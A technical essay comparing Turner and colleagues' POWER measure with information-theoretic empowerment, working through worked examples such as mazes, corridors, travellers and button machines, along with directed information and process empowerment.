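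A new action raises empowerment only if its divergence from the centre is greater than the radius. At the vending machine, the centre gives each prize a probability of 1/4 and the token 1/2, and the radius is 0.5 bits. Suppose the owner adds a third button that gives a token 80 per cent of the time and each prize 10 per cent of the time. Its divergence from the centre is about 0.28 bits, so empowerment stays at 0.5 bits. Yet the new button would help someone who wants tokens, because no combination of the first two buttons can produce a token more than half of the time.

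Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, connect the radius to goals. They study agents that learn a set of skills before they are given a task. The channel runs from the choice of a policy to the states it visits, with earlier visits weighted more heavily. The agent starts with one distribution over states, and an opponent then picks the reward function. The agent can switch to another achievable distribution, but it incurs a penalty equal to the divergence of the new distribution from the old one. Its total loss is this penalty plus any reward it still misses compared with the best policy. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the smallest worst-case loss the agent can guarantee equals the capacity of the channel.

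Nothing limits the size of the rewards, so the opponent can make them large enough that the agent has to switch almost completely to the best policy. Only the penalty for switching then matters, and the best starting point is the centre. In this setting, capacity relates to the worst goal, while POWER averages over goals. The result also depends on using the divergence to measure the penalty, which Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge is an idealised model of learning.

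### How an empowerment-driven agent chooses

Blahut–Arimoto produces a probability for each action. Salge and colleagues stress that these probabilities are only part of calculating how the agent could affect the world. The agent then decides what to do by a different rule.

Suppose an agent at a fork can turn left into a dead end or right into a square with four exits. Its one-step empowerment at the fork is 1 bit, a maximum reached by choosing each turn with probability one half. An agent that acted on those probabilities would enter the dead end half of the time. An empowerment-driven agent instead compares the empowerment of the states it could reach next. The dead end scores 0 bits and the square scores 2, so the agent always turns right.

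If moves are uncertain, the agent takes the action with the highest expected empowerment,

Σ p(s′ | s, a) × empowerment(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Leibfried and colleagues make the same distinction between using the capacity-achieving mix as a policy and seeking out highly empowered states. Because the second rule averages bits, it can favour gambles. Suppose one action leads for certain to a state with 1 bit, and another leads to the four-exit square with probability 0.6 and to the dead end otherwise. The gamble has an expected empowerment of 1.2 bits, so the agent takes it, and accepts a 40 per cent chance of losing all its influence.

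Jung and colleagues tested this rule on several simulated machines, including a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it in a single push. An agent that looked three actions ahead swung the pendulum back and forth until it was upright, then kept it balanced for the rest of the 20-second run. The agent behaved almost like a controller they had optimised for that goal. They also tested a bicycle that stops for good when it falls over. After a fall, every action has the same result and empowerment is zero, so the rule steers the agent away from falling.

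These tasks suit empowerment because success mostly means staying in control. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent following this rule won't seek a goal state that has low empowerment. In a later experiment, where the agent had to learn how the pendulum moves, Jung and colleagues scored only the average predicted next state, because averaging empowerment over all the possible next states would have taken too much computation. They report that this didn't change their results.

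### Continuous states

If actions and readings can be any real number and there is no noise, capacity can be infinite, because an agent could encode a message of any length in the decimal places of one action. With a finite list of actions, the score is finite but may be useless. If every sequence of actions leads to a slightly different reading, every state gets the same maximum score, the logarithm of the number of sequences.

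Both problems disappear if the sensor has a limited resolution. Suppose an agent can move to any point on a one-metre track and its sensor can distinguish points 10 centimetres apart. The sensor can distinguish about 10 positions, so the agent's empowerment is about 3.3 bits. On a two-metre track it can distinguish about 20, which gives 4.3 bits. Improving the resolution to 1 centimetre adds about 3.3 bits to both scores, so they still differ by 1 bit.

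Adding random noise has a similar effect, but someone has to choose how much. Outcomes stay distinct if there is too little noise, and overlap so much that the agent's actions seem to make no difference if there is too much. Jung and colleagues set the amount for each task by trial and error. In *C-STEP*, Daubt and Redder (2026) avoid this choice for machines that move without noise. They argue that a small, fixed amount of noise shifts every state's score by the same amount, so they leave it out and use the logarithm of the volume of states that the machine can reach in a given time. The scores can then be negative, but they still rank the states.

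## When do the two rank states alike?

POWER and empowerment always rank states alike in the simplest worlds, where the agent acts once and each action has only one possible result, because both increase with the number of different outcomes a state offers. If a state offers n outcomes, the best mix of actions makes them all equally likely, so empowerment is log₂ n bits. Salge and colleagues conclude that empowerment in any deterministic world is the logarithm of the number of sensor readings the agent can reach. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, POWER is the expected value of the highest of n draws, which is n/(n+1).

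| Outcomes | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.800 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.889 |
| 32 | 5 | 0.970 |

Both columns rise with the number of outcomes, so they rank any two states in the same order. However, they rise at different rates. Each doubling adds one bit of empowerment, but POWER rises by 0.167 from one outcome to two and by only 0.081 from eight to 32.

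### Other reward distributions

The shared order doesn't depend on the rewards being uniform. Let F(t) be the probability that a reward is at most t. If all rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, adding one more outcome to the existing n raises the expected best by

∫ F(t)ⁿ (1 − F(t)) dt.

The integrand is the probability that all n existing rewards are at most t and the new one is above t. Unless every reward is always the same number, F(t) lies strictly between 0 and 1 over some range of t, so the gain is positive. More outcomes therefore mean more POWER, as long as the average reward is finite. The gain shrinks as n grows, because F(t)ⁿ shrinks.

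Only the spacing between the scores depends on the reward distribution. Under single-goal rewards, one of K states is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. An agent that can choose among n outcomes has a POWER of n/K, the probability that it can reach the valuable state. These rewards aren't independent, since only one state can be valuable, but the order of the scores does not change. Each extra outcome now adds the same amount, 1/K.

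Exponential rewards have no upper limit, and large values become steadily rarer. If n independent rewards each have an average of 1, the expected value of the largest is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. This is also the expected time until the last of n light bulbs fails, if their lifetimes follow the same distribution. The first bulb fails after 1/n on average. The others are then as good as new, so the next failure takes another 1/(n−1) on average, and so on until the last bulb, which adds 1.

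The Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values such as the highest flood of the year, matches empowerment exactly. A standard Gumbel reward is at most t with probability exp(−e⁻ᵗ). All n rewards are at most t with probability

exp(−n e⁻ᵗ) = exp(−e^−(t − ln n)),

which is the same distribution moved up by ln n. The average of one draw is about 0.577, so POWER is ln n + 0.577. In terms of bits, this is 0.693 times empowerment plus a constant.

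| Outcomes | Single-goal (K = 32) | Exponential | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 1.000 | 0.577 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 1.500 | 1.270 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 2.083 | 1.963 |
| 8 | 0.250 | 2.718 | 2.657 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 4.058 | 4.043 |

Turner and colleagues define POWER only for bounded rewards, which excludes the exponential and Gumbel columns. By capping Gumbel rewards at high and low enough values, we could make POWER follow the logarithm as closely as we like over any finite range of n. No bounded distribution can follow it for all n, because the logarithm grows without limit and POWER can't exceed the highest possible reward.

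The argument requires every outcome's reward to have the same distribution. If one outcome is always worth 0.9, a state that leads only there has more POWER than a state that leads to two outcomes with rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, even though the first state has no empowerment. In such cases, the state with more outcomes still has at least as much POWER under most ways of reassigning the reward distributions among the outcomes (Proposition 6.6).

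### A sure four or a gamble

If every move has a certain result, an agent choosing where to go next needs only the order of the states. If moves are uncertain, the agent has to average the states' scores, so the gaps between them can affect its choice.

Suppose an agent comes to a fork where the left road leads to a state with four outcomes. The right road leads to a state with one outcome or a state with 32, each with probability one half. With uniform rewards, expected POWER is 0.80 on the left and (0.500 + 0.970)/2, or about 0.73, on the right. Expected empowerment is 2 bits on the left and (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 bits on the right. So an agent that seeks POWER goes left and an agent that seeks empowerment goes right, even though both measures rank the three states in the same order.

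The gamble is as good as about 2.8 certain outcomes under POWER with uniform rewards, and about 5.7 under empowerment.

We can also vary the chance of reaching the state with 32 outcomes. The last column below gives the probability at which the right road becomes the better choice.

| Measure | Left road | Right road | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.800 | 0.735 | 64% |
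| POWER, single-goal rewards (K = 32) | 0.125 | 0.516 | 10% |
| POWER, exponential rewards | 2.083 | 2.529 | 35% |
| POWER, Gumbel rewards | 1.963 | 2.310 | 40% |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 2.5 bits | 40% |

So the disagreement between POWER and empowerment depends partly on the reward distribution. With uniform rewards, POWER increases unusually little as options are added, because the best of four draws already averages 0.8 out of a possible 1, and 28 more can't add much. A long list of options is worth far more when good outcomes are rare, which can happen even with bounded, independent rewards. Suppose each outcome is worth 1 with probability 1/100 and nothing otherwise. POWER is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.039 for four outcomes and 0.275 for 32. The right road scores about 0.143, so the agent that seeks POWER also takes the gamble.

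Expected POWER is what the agent would earn per step, on average, if it had to pick a road first and learned its goal on arrival. An agent that will have uniform rewards but picks its road by expected empowerment, measured in bits, therefore gives up about 0.065 per step. Expected empowerment has the same meaning as expected POWER only when the rewards are spaced like logarithms, as in the Gumbel case, so averaging bits implicitly makes an assumption about the agent's goals.

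### When one menu contains another

Counting outcomes no longer works when actions have uncertain results, but the measures still agree under a more general condition. An agent can always mix its actions, for example by rolling a die to decide which button to press. If every item on menu A is a mixture of items on menu B, an agent with menu B can imitate anything an agent with menu A can do, so A never scores higher than B on either measure.

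For POWER, a mixture of actions is worth the average of their values under any given reward function, and an average is never higher than the best value in it. The best item on B is therefore worth at least as much as the best item on A. This is true for every reward function, so it is still true after averaging over any distribution of them.

For empowerment, we can use the centre and radius of a menu. A mixture diverges from a reference distribution by no more than the most divergent action in the mixture. If the reference is the centre of B, every item on B lies within B's radius of it, so every item on A does too. A's radius is the smallest worst-case divergence any reference can achieve, so it is no larger than B's.

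The slippery version of *wait* is an example. Its menu is {(0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9)}, and an agent with reliable moves can imitate the first item by going to chocolate nine times in ten and to hug otherwise. The slippery state therefore cannot score higher than the reliable one on either measure. It scores lower on both, with a POWER of 0.63 compared with 0.67 and an empowerment of 0.53 bits compared with 1 bit.

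In information theory, this relation is called input-degradedness. *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels* (Nasser, 2017) defines one channel as input-degraded from another if randomising the input of the second can simulate the first. Nasser had in mind an engineer who has designed a good decoder (the device that turns received signals back into messages) for one channel and wants to use it on another. If the old channel is input-degraded from the new one, the same decoder will make no more errors on the new channel, provided the sender uses the best code for it.

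Nasser also proves that two channels are input-degraded from each other exactly when they have the same extreme points, which are the output distributions that no mixture of the others can reproduce. Adding an action that only repeats or mixes the effects of other actions therefore leaves both POWER and empowerment unchanged.

### Is the condition necessary?

Nasser's main theorem is about a game in which a player sees a symbol and chooses an input, the channel produces a random output, and the player receives a payoff that depends on the symbol and the output. If we read the symbol as the agent's goal, the input as its action and the output as the outcome, the best average payoff is one-step POWER with all goals equally likely. By the theorem, one channel is input-degraded from another exactly when its best average payoff is no higher than the other's in every such game.

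The condition is therefore necessary for POWER. If menu A contains an option that no mixture of B's options can reproduce, A has strictly more POWER for some goals. With only two outcomes, each menu covers a range of probabilities. The safe action always leads to chocolate and the risky one does so half of the time, so an agent can mix them to get any probability of chocolate from 0.5 to 1. At the slippery *wait* state it can get any probability from 0.1 to 0.9, so neither range contains the other.

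If only chocolate has value, the safe and risky actions give a POWER of 1 and the slippery state gives 0.9. If only the hug has value, the scores are 0.5 and 0.9. Empowerment doesn't depend on goals, so in both cases it is 0.32 bits for the safe and risky actions and 0.53 bits for the slippery state. Its ranking therefore matches POWER's when only the hug has value, but not when only chocolate does. Whenever neither menu contains the other, each has more POWER for some goals, so empowerment's single ranking can't match POWER's for every goal.

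For empowerment, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the slippery state has more empowerment here even though its menu doesn't contain the other state's. So if one state has at least as much POWER as another whatever the goals are, it also has at least as much empowerment, but the reverse isn't true.

Containment also fails when two states lead to different places. For example, a menu of chocolate or hug doesn't lie within the mixtures of tea, coffee and cake. But if the rewards for all outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, swapping the names of outcomes doesn't change POWER. It doesn't change empowerment either, as long as the sensor can tell the outcomes apart. If we swap chocolate with tea and hug with coffee, the smaller menu lies inside the larger one. The agreement on counting outcomes is a special case of this renaming argument.

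Shannon's ordering of channels is broader still, because it allows randomisation at both the input and the output. If one channel contains another in this sense, any code for the contained channel has an equally good counterpart for the containing one, which therefore has at least as much capacity. Nasser shows that input-degradedness is a special case, and his follow-up, *A Characterization of the Shannon Ordering of Communication Channels* (2017), derives a similar characterisation for the whole ordering. A state whose channel contains another's has at least as much empowerment, but it may have less POWER, because changing the outputs also changes what the agent ends up with.

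### A corridor of five cells

An agent that can move repeatedly has a different menu for every horizon or discount rate, so we also have to specify which versions of the two measures we are comparing. For example, an agent in a corridor of five cells can move left, move right or stay at each step, and moving into a wall leaves it where it is. The agent knows its position, and the rewards are uniform and independent.

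After one step, the agent can be in any of two cells if it started at an end and any of three otherwise. One-step empowerment is therefore 1 bit at the ends and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits in the other cells. As γ approaches 0, only the reward at the next step counts, so POWER approaches the expected maximum of two reward draws at the ends (2/3) and of three elsewhere (3/4). Both measures therefore rank the cells in the same order, with the three inner cells tied.

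With four steps, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits everywhere. At γ = 1 the length of the walk doesn't matter, so the agent settles in the best of the five cells wherever it starts, and POWER is 5/6 everywhere.

| | End | Next to end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, 1 step | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Empowerment, 2 steps | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.32 |
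| Empowerment, 3 steps | 2.00 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Empowerment, 4 steps | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| POWER, γ → 0 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| POWER, γ = 0.99 | 0.828 | 0.831 | 0.832 |
| POWER, γ → 1 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

The figures for γ = 0.99 come from an approximation that works for patient agents. Such an agent nearly always walks straight to the best cell and stays there. All it loses is the difference between the best reward and the rewards of the cells it crosses on the way. The best of five draws averages 5/6 and each of the others averages half of that, so each crossed cell costs 5/12 on average, with a weight of about 1 − γ. From an end, the number of cells to cross is 0, 0, 1, 2 or 3, depending on which cell is best, and the average is 1.2. The averages for the other two positions are 0.6 and 0.4. This gives

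POWER ≈ 5/6 − (1 − γ) × 5/12 × (average number of cells to cross).

Empowerment becomes equal across all states once the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach any cell from any other. Differences in POWER shrink gradually as γ approaches 1, and at γ = 0.99 the middle cell still leads its neighbours by about 0.001. At the other extreme, the middle cell and its neighbours tie in POWER only in the limit as γ goes to 0. For a small positive γ, the middle cell leads by about γ/60 because it has better access to the cells two steps away.

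Salge and colleagues warn that empowerment can be flat, a problem they call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". If an agent can do everything wherever it is, empowerment gives it no reason to prefer one place to another, so the measure can guide the agent only if its abilities or senses are limited. For the corridor, a designer would have to choose a horizon shorter than four steps. With POWER, any discount rate below 1 would in principle separate the states, but the differences may be too small to matter or to estimate reliably by sampling.

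### Empowerment in a maze

Klyubin and colleagues did a larger version of this exercise in their first paper. They gave the agent a sensor for its position and calculated empowerment for every cell of a 10 by 10 maze at four horizons. Moves always succeed unless a wall is in the way, so each score is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach, and we can convert it back to that number.

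| Horizon | Empowerment (bits) | Reachable cells | Open grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 to 2.32 | 2 to 5 | 5 |
| 2 steps | 1.58 to 3.70 | 3 to 13 | 13 |
| 5 steps | 3.46 to 5.52 | 11 to 46 | 61 |
| 10 steps | 4.50 to 6.41 | about 23 to 85 | 221 |

The last column gives the number of cells reachable within n steps on an infinite grid without walls, which is 2n² + 2n + 1. The best-placed cell in the maze matches this number for up to two steps, but by five steps the walls have cut off a quarter of the cells. With enough steps, every cell would have the same score of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits.

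Klyubin and colleagues then plotted each cell's ten-step empowerment against the average length of the shortest paths from that cell to the others. Someone who may have to go anywhere in the maze would want to start where this average is low. They found that the two measures were "roughly anti-correlated", so cells with shorter average paths tended to have higher empowerment. They gave no correlation coefficient and tested only one maze, so the result is only suggestive.

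It does bear on POWER, though, because average distance is closely related to POWER under single-goal rewards. Suppose the goal is one of the K cells, picked at random, and the agent has to cross m cells to reach it. It earns nothing while it crosses them and 1 per step from then on, which contributes γᵐ. Averaging over the possible goals gives

POWER(s) = (1/K) Σ γᵐ,

with m = 0 for the agent's own cell and the cells next to it. As γ approaches 0, only those cells count, so POWER is the number of cells within one step divided by K, and it puts cells in the same order as one-step empowerment. As γ approaches 1, γᵐ is close to 1 − (1 − γ)m, and POWER ranks cells by their average distance to the rest. The plot by Klyubin and colleagues therefore amounts to a comparison between ten-step empowerment and the POWER of a very patient agent with a single goal.

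Between these extremes, the measures treat distance differently. Ten-step empowerment fully counts a cell ten steps away and excludes one eleven steps away, while POWER at γ = 0.9 gives them weights of 0.39 and 0.35. The rankings will usually be similar if the number of reachable cells grows similarly with distance from every starting point, but they can differ if something important lies just beyond empowerment's horizon.

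Salge and colleagues report that Anthony and co-workers (2008) later found the same relationship in a world with a movable box and in random networks. Empowerment, which depends only on what is nearby, again reflected how central a state was overall. The relationship failed in the box world when the box was beyond the agent's horizon. Salge and colleagues say that nobody has characterised the environments in which it holds, but they suspect that it needs a world with roughly the same structure throughout.

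### Boxes and spacing

In another experiment, Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an infinite grid where the agent has five actions. Without the box, five-step empowerment is log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits everywhere. A fixed box blocks some routes, so empowerment near it falls to as low as 5.86 bits, or 58 reachable cells. If the agent can push the box and see where it is, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can reach about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's.

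POWER would rank the states in the same order as empowerment if the agent kept whatever arrangement it had reached after five steps and each arrangement had its own independent reward. With uniform rewards, the scores would be 58/59, 61/62 and 221/222, or about 0.983, 0.984 and 0.995. Being able to push a box more than triples the number of possible results and adds almost two bits of empowerment, but it raises POWER by only about 0.011. With single-goal rewards, it would more than triple POWER. An agent deciding whether to risk something for access to the box would need to know which of these figures to use.

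### Maps of POWER

Harris has mapped POWER for similar worlds, estimating it by sampling with uniform independent rewards. In his smallest example, a 3 by 3 grid, POWER is highest in the centre. Every cell is within two steps of the centre, while opposite corners are four steps apart.

On this grid, every version of POWER and empowerment that we have checked ranks the centre highest, then the middle of an edge, then a corner. In one step the agent can reach three cells from a corner, four from the middle of an edge and five from the centre. Empowerment is then 1.58, 2 and 2.32 bits, and POWER as γ approaches 0 is 0.75, 0.80 and 0.83. In two steps the agent can reach six, seven and nine cells, so two-step empowerment gives the same order. The total distances to all the other cells are 18, 15 and 12, so a patient agent with a single goal also does best in the centre and worst in a corner.

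The effect of the discount rate is clearer in Harris's maze. At γ = 0.01, POWER is highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it is roughly the same for all cells of the same type. This pattern matches the number of cells the agent can choose from for its next step. It has two at a dead end, three in a corridor and four at a three-way junction, which correspond to 1, 1.58 and 2 bits of one-step empowerment.

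Harris then compares two junctions with the same number of immediate moves. The agent needs at least ten steps to reach the bottom right corner of the maze from one junction, but can reach any cell within seven steps from the other. A short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at both. At γ = 0.99, the high values gather around a few cells near the centre of the maze, and the better-connected junction has more POWER. Harris found the same change on an irregular grid of 220 cells when he raised γ from 0.1 to 0.99, and he calls it "robustly reproducible". In Klyubin and colleagues' maze, increasing the horizon similarly moved the high empowerment values from cells with few walls around them to central cells.

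This is good but indirect evidence that POWER and empowerment often give high values to the same features of a maze. Neither Klyubin and colleagues nor Harris calculated both measures for the same maze, so we can compare only the general pattern, not the ranking of individual cells.

The maps can also exaggerate differences in POWER. Harris concludes that value concentrates in fewer states as agents become more far-sighted, but he means POWER relative to other cells at the same discount rate. In his animation of changing discount rates, the colours run from the lowest to the highest value in each frame, so a tiny difference can look as large as a big one. Moves in a maze like this can be undone, so at γ = 0.99 neighbouring cells differ by at most 0.01, and a far-sighted agent loses very little by standing somewhere other than the highest-POWER cell.

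In Harris's mazes, absolute POWER increases with the planning horizon, because an agent that can stay where it is never has to give up a good reward for a worse one. Harris says it always does, but the POWER of the house with the cottage falls as γ rises.

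## What changes when choices are spread over time?

In corridors and mazes, where an agent can stop anywhere and go back the way it came, POWER and empowerment are usually highest in the same places. Without those freedoms, their rankings can differ even when every move has a certain result. Empowerment is usually calculated for a single time, n steps ahead, assuming that the agent fixed all n actions at the start. POWER adds up rewards over all later times and lets the agent choose each action as it goes. Turner and colleagues compare the two in an appendix and argue that considering only a single time misjudges how much control an agent has.

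### Horizon and discount rate

Turner and colleagues object that empowerment's horizon is an arbitrary choice that ignores the agent's discount rate. In some cases, though, the horizon and the discount rate have similar effects. Suppose one hotel lobby opens directly onto four rooms, and another leads through a passage two cells long to sixteen rooms. Guests can't stop in the passage, and they never leave a room once they enter it. With a horizon of one or two steps, empowerment is 2 bits in the first lobby and 0 in the second. From three steps onwards, it is still 2 bits in the first lobby but 4 in the second.

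POWER makes the same switch as γ rises. With uniform independent rewards, it is 4/5 in the first lobby at every discount rate. In the second lobby, the first two steps have a combined weight of 1 − γ² and an average reward of 1/2. The later steps have a weight of γ² and earn the best of sixteen draws, so

POWER(second lobby) = (1 − γ²)/2 + γ² × 16/17.

This exceeds 4/5 once γ is above about 0.82.

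A common rule of thumb converts a discount rate into a horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps, but it does not make empowerment and POWER agree on the two lobbies. At γ = 0.75 the rule gives four steps. Four-step empowerment is higher in the second lobby, while POWER is higher in the first (0.8 against 0.748). The measures disagree because four-step empowerment gives no weight to the two steps in the passage, which make up 44 per cent of the weight in POWER.

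In other cases, no single horizon gives a sensible answer. Turner and colleagues draw a state whose empowerment depends on whether the horizon n is odd or even, so it never converges as n grows. The same happens with a commuter who can go to either of two offices each morning but has to return home each evening. If each journey counts as one step, her empowerment at home is 1 bit for odd n and 0 bits for even n. At either office it is the reverse, so whether home or the office scores higher depends entirely on whether n is odd or even.

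POWER at home is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), because she gets the better office on odd steps and home on even ones. At an office it is (1/2 + 2γ/3)/(1 + γ). POWER is higher at home for every discount rate below 1, and both equal 7/12 when γ = 1.

The commuter's empowerment oscillates because she can't stay put. If an agent in a deterministic world can always wait, it can reach in n + 1 steps any state it can reach in n, so its empowerment never falls as the horizon grows. We could also smooth out the oscillation by averaging empowerment over all horizons, with weights that shrink like POWER's discount on later rewards. Home would then score higher than the office, as it does under POWER. But averaging can't distinguish two states that have the same empowerment at every horizon.

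### Control over the route

Turner and colleagues' second example is a pair of states like that. In our version, two travellers each spend one day on the road and then settle in a town for good. Both can take the coast road or the mountain road. For the first traveller, the coast road leads only to a port town and the mountain road only to a lake town. For the second, the roads meet at a junction, so either road can lead to either town.

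Each traveller can be on either of two roads after one step, and in either of two towns after two or more. Empowerment is therefore 1 bit for both travellers at every horizon.

But the second traveller can do more. Suppose the coast road and the lake are worth 1 each and everything else is worth nothing. The second traveller can have both, while the first has to choose between them.

Suppose the four rewards are independent and uniform, and γ = 1/2, so the day on the road has the same weight as all the later days together. The second traveller picks the better road and then the better town. The reward from each choice is the larger of two draws, which averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3.

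The first traveller does equally well if the better road happens to lead to the better town, which has probability 1/2. Otherwise, the first traveller has to give up one of the two advantages and will give up the smaller one. The gap between two uniform draws is larger than u with probability (1 − u)², so two independent gaps are both larger than u with probability (1 − u)⁴. The smaller gap therefore averages

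∫₀¹ (1 − u)⁴ du = 1/5.

This loss has a weight of 1/2 and occurs half of the time, so the average reduction is 1/20. The first traveller's POWER is 2/3 − 1/20 = 37/60, or about 0.617.

The difference in POWER shrinks as the travellers become more patient. The first traveller's POWER is 0.651 at γ = 0.9 and 0.665 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 both travellers have 2/3, because one day on the road no longer counts. The difference also vanishes as γ approaches 0, when only the choice of road counts. So POWER matches the tie in endpoint empowerment only at the two extremes of γ.

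The result doesn't depend on the rewards being uniform. The first traveller's options are a relabelled copy of some of the second's, so the second has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions (Turner and colleagues, Proposition 6.6).

The house with a cottage and the first of two flats are another such pair. After any number of steps, an agent starting at the house can be at the house or the cottage, and one starting in the first flat can be in either flat. Both states therefore have 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon, but the house has less POWER because the agent can stay at the cottage only one night at a time. That limit is permanent, so the gap in POWER grows as the agent becomes more patient. It reaches 1/12 at γ = 1, whereas the travellers' gap disappears there.

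### Plans that can respond

Because nothing has been random so far, an agent loses nothing by choosing its actions in advance. It does lose something if it would learn anything useful along the way.

An agent faces a machine with two buttons, left and right. The first press turns on a light, which is red or green with equal probability whichever button the agent presses. If the light is red, pressing left next leads to place A and pressing right leads to place B. If it is green, the buttons are swapped. The agent then stays in A or B, and neither place shows what colour the light was.

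An agent that watches the light can choose where it ends up. At γ = 1 its POWER is 2/3, the same as if left always led to A and right always led to B. When γ is below 1, the step on which the light comes on also counts, and POWER is (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, which is about 0.583 at γ = 1/2.

Open-loop empowerment is zero because any sequence of buttons the agent fixes in advance leads to A half of the time and to B the other half, so the final place carries no information about the sequence. It would still be zero if the machine ignored the second press and tossed a coin instead, but POWER would then be only 1/2.

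The score also depends on the final state not recording the light's colour. If A and B each had a lamp that still showed the colour, an observer could work out the second press from the place and the lamp. Open-loop empowerment would then be 1 bit, although the agent's ability to choose between A and B would not change.

Once the light is on, the agent has 1 bit of one-step empowerment under either colour. The score of zero comes from averaging the two situations before measuring the channel's capacity. Salge and colleagues credit Capdepuy with the general rule that empowerment calculated without knowing the state of the world is never higher than the average empowerment of an agent that knows it.

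POWER needs no such correction, because a policy already specifies an action for every state, whichever colour the light is. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios, but the machine example shows how large the difference can be when the right action depends on something the agent can only learn later.

### Counting whole trajectories

At the end of their appendix, Turner and colleagues suggest fixing this by measuring how much information actions carry to the whole trajectory, meaning every state on the way, instead of only to the final state. They don't work out any examples, but the ones above are easy to recalculate with this measure.

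If every move is certain, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of different trajectories. The first traveller has two possible journeys and the second has four, so they score 1 bit and 2 bits. Over two steps, the house has three trajectories, because the agent can't be at the cottage on both nights, and the first flat has four. Over ten steps, the house has 144 trajectories (7.2 bits) and the flat has 1,024 (10 bits). Trajectory capacity therefore ranks both pairs in the same order as POWER.

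It also removes the commuter's oscillation. A longer trajectory contains all the shorter ones, so the count never falls as the horizon grows. Over five steps she makes three choices of office if she starts at home and two if she starts at an office. Over six steps she makes three wherever she starts.

The trajectory at the machine includes the colour of the light. Anyone who sees the colour and the final place can identify the second press, so the capacity is 1 bit even if the agent fixes its presses in advance. The coin-tossing machine still has zero capacity.

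However, recording the light doesn't always make up for being unable to respond to it. Suppose another machine has eight buttons. The first press turns on a light, as before. If it is red, the odd-numbered buttons then open a door to a hall and the even-numbered ones drop the agent into a pit permanently. If it is green, the effects are swapped. In the hall, each button leads to a different room, where the agent stays. An agent that fixes its presses in advance falls into the pit half the time. The trajectory shows whether its second press was odd or even, which provides at most 1 bit. Half the time, it also shows which of the eight rooms the agent chose, which provides another 3 bits. The capacity is therefore 1 + 3/2 = 2.5 bits.

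That is less than the log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of a plain choice among six rooms. But an agent that watches the light can choose any of nine endings, including the pit, so at γ = 1 its POWER is 9/10, compared with 6/7 for the six rooms.

### Directed information

To let the agent respond, we have to maximise over policies instead of fixed sequences. But ordinary mutual information can then be misleading. Suppose an agent at the coin-tossing machine presses left whenever the light is red and right whenever it is green. Its presses change nothing, but they share 1 bit of information with the trajectory because information has passed from the light to the agent.

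Massey's directed information, published in 1990, leaves out this backward flow. If action Aₜ leads to state Sₜ, the directed information from actions to states over n steps is

I(A → S) = Σₜ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁).

Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the next state, given all the states up to that point. At the coin-tossing machine, the agent's first press doesn't affect the light and its second press doesn't affect the coin, so both terms are zero.

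*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) credits Capdepuy with redefining empowerment in this way, and *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) starts from the directed form. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) maximise the directed form over all policies that can respond to the history. They point out that this maximum is never smaller than open-loop or endpoint empowerment, because the policies include fixed action sequences and the trajectory includes the final state. In a deterministic world, the maximum is again the logarithm of the number of trajectories.

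The scores for the travellers, the house and the flat are therefore the same as under trajectory capacity. The machine with two buttons also still scores 1 bit. For the machine with eight buttons, let p be the probability that the agent chooses to open the door. The directed information is H(p) + 3p, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The maximum is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, at p = 8/9, so the machine now scores higher than the six rooms, as it does under POWER.

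### Process empowerment

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, take a different approach. They let the agent respond to what it observes, but they still measure information about the final state only. Process empowerment is the maximum, over all policies that can use the history, of

I(Sₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁, A₁, …, Aₙ).

They calculate it with an extension of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm that keeps a separate policy for each step and updates them repeatedly.

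The main example is a windy bridge, three steps long, with water on both sides and a wide open area beyond it. An agent that falls into the water can do nothing more, and the wind sends 30 per cent of moves to a random neighbouring cell. Open-loop empowerment falls as the agent approaches the middle of the bridge, because many fixed sequences of actions end in the water. An agent that moves towards higher open-loop empowerment therefore never crosses. Process empowerment rises steadily along the bridge, because a policy can correct for each gust. The two versions are equal without wind, and the gap between their average scores widens as the wind gets stronger.

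In a second test, Tiomkin and colleagues combined empowerment with a fixed instruction to move right along a hallway containing a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. With a horizon of three steps, both versions of empowerment helped the agent get around the obstacle when there was no noise, but only process empowerment did when 20 per cent of moves were random. These small demonstrations were designed to bring out the difference, but they show that feedback can change what an empowerment-driven agent does.

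Process empowerment gives the machine with two buttons 1 bit, because the light and the second press together determine the final place. But Tiomkin and colleagues show that it equals open-loop empowerment whenever the world is deterministic, so it doesn't solve the problem of the two travellers, who both still score 1 bit, as do the house and the flat.

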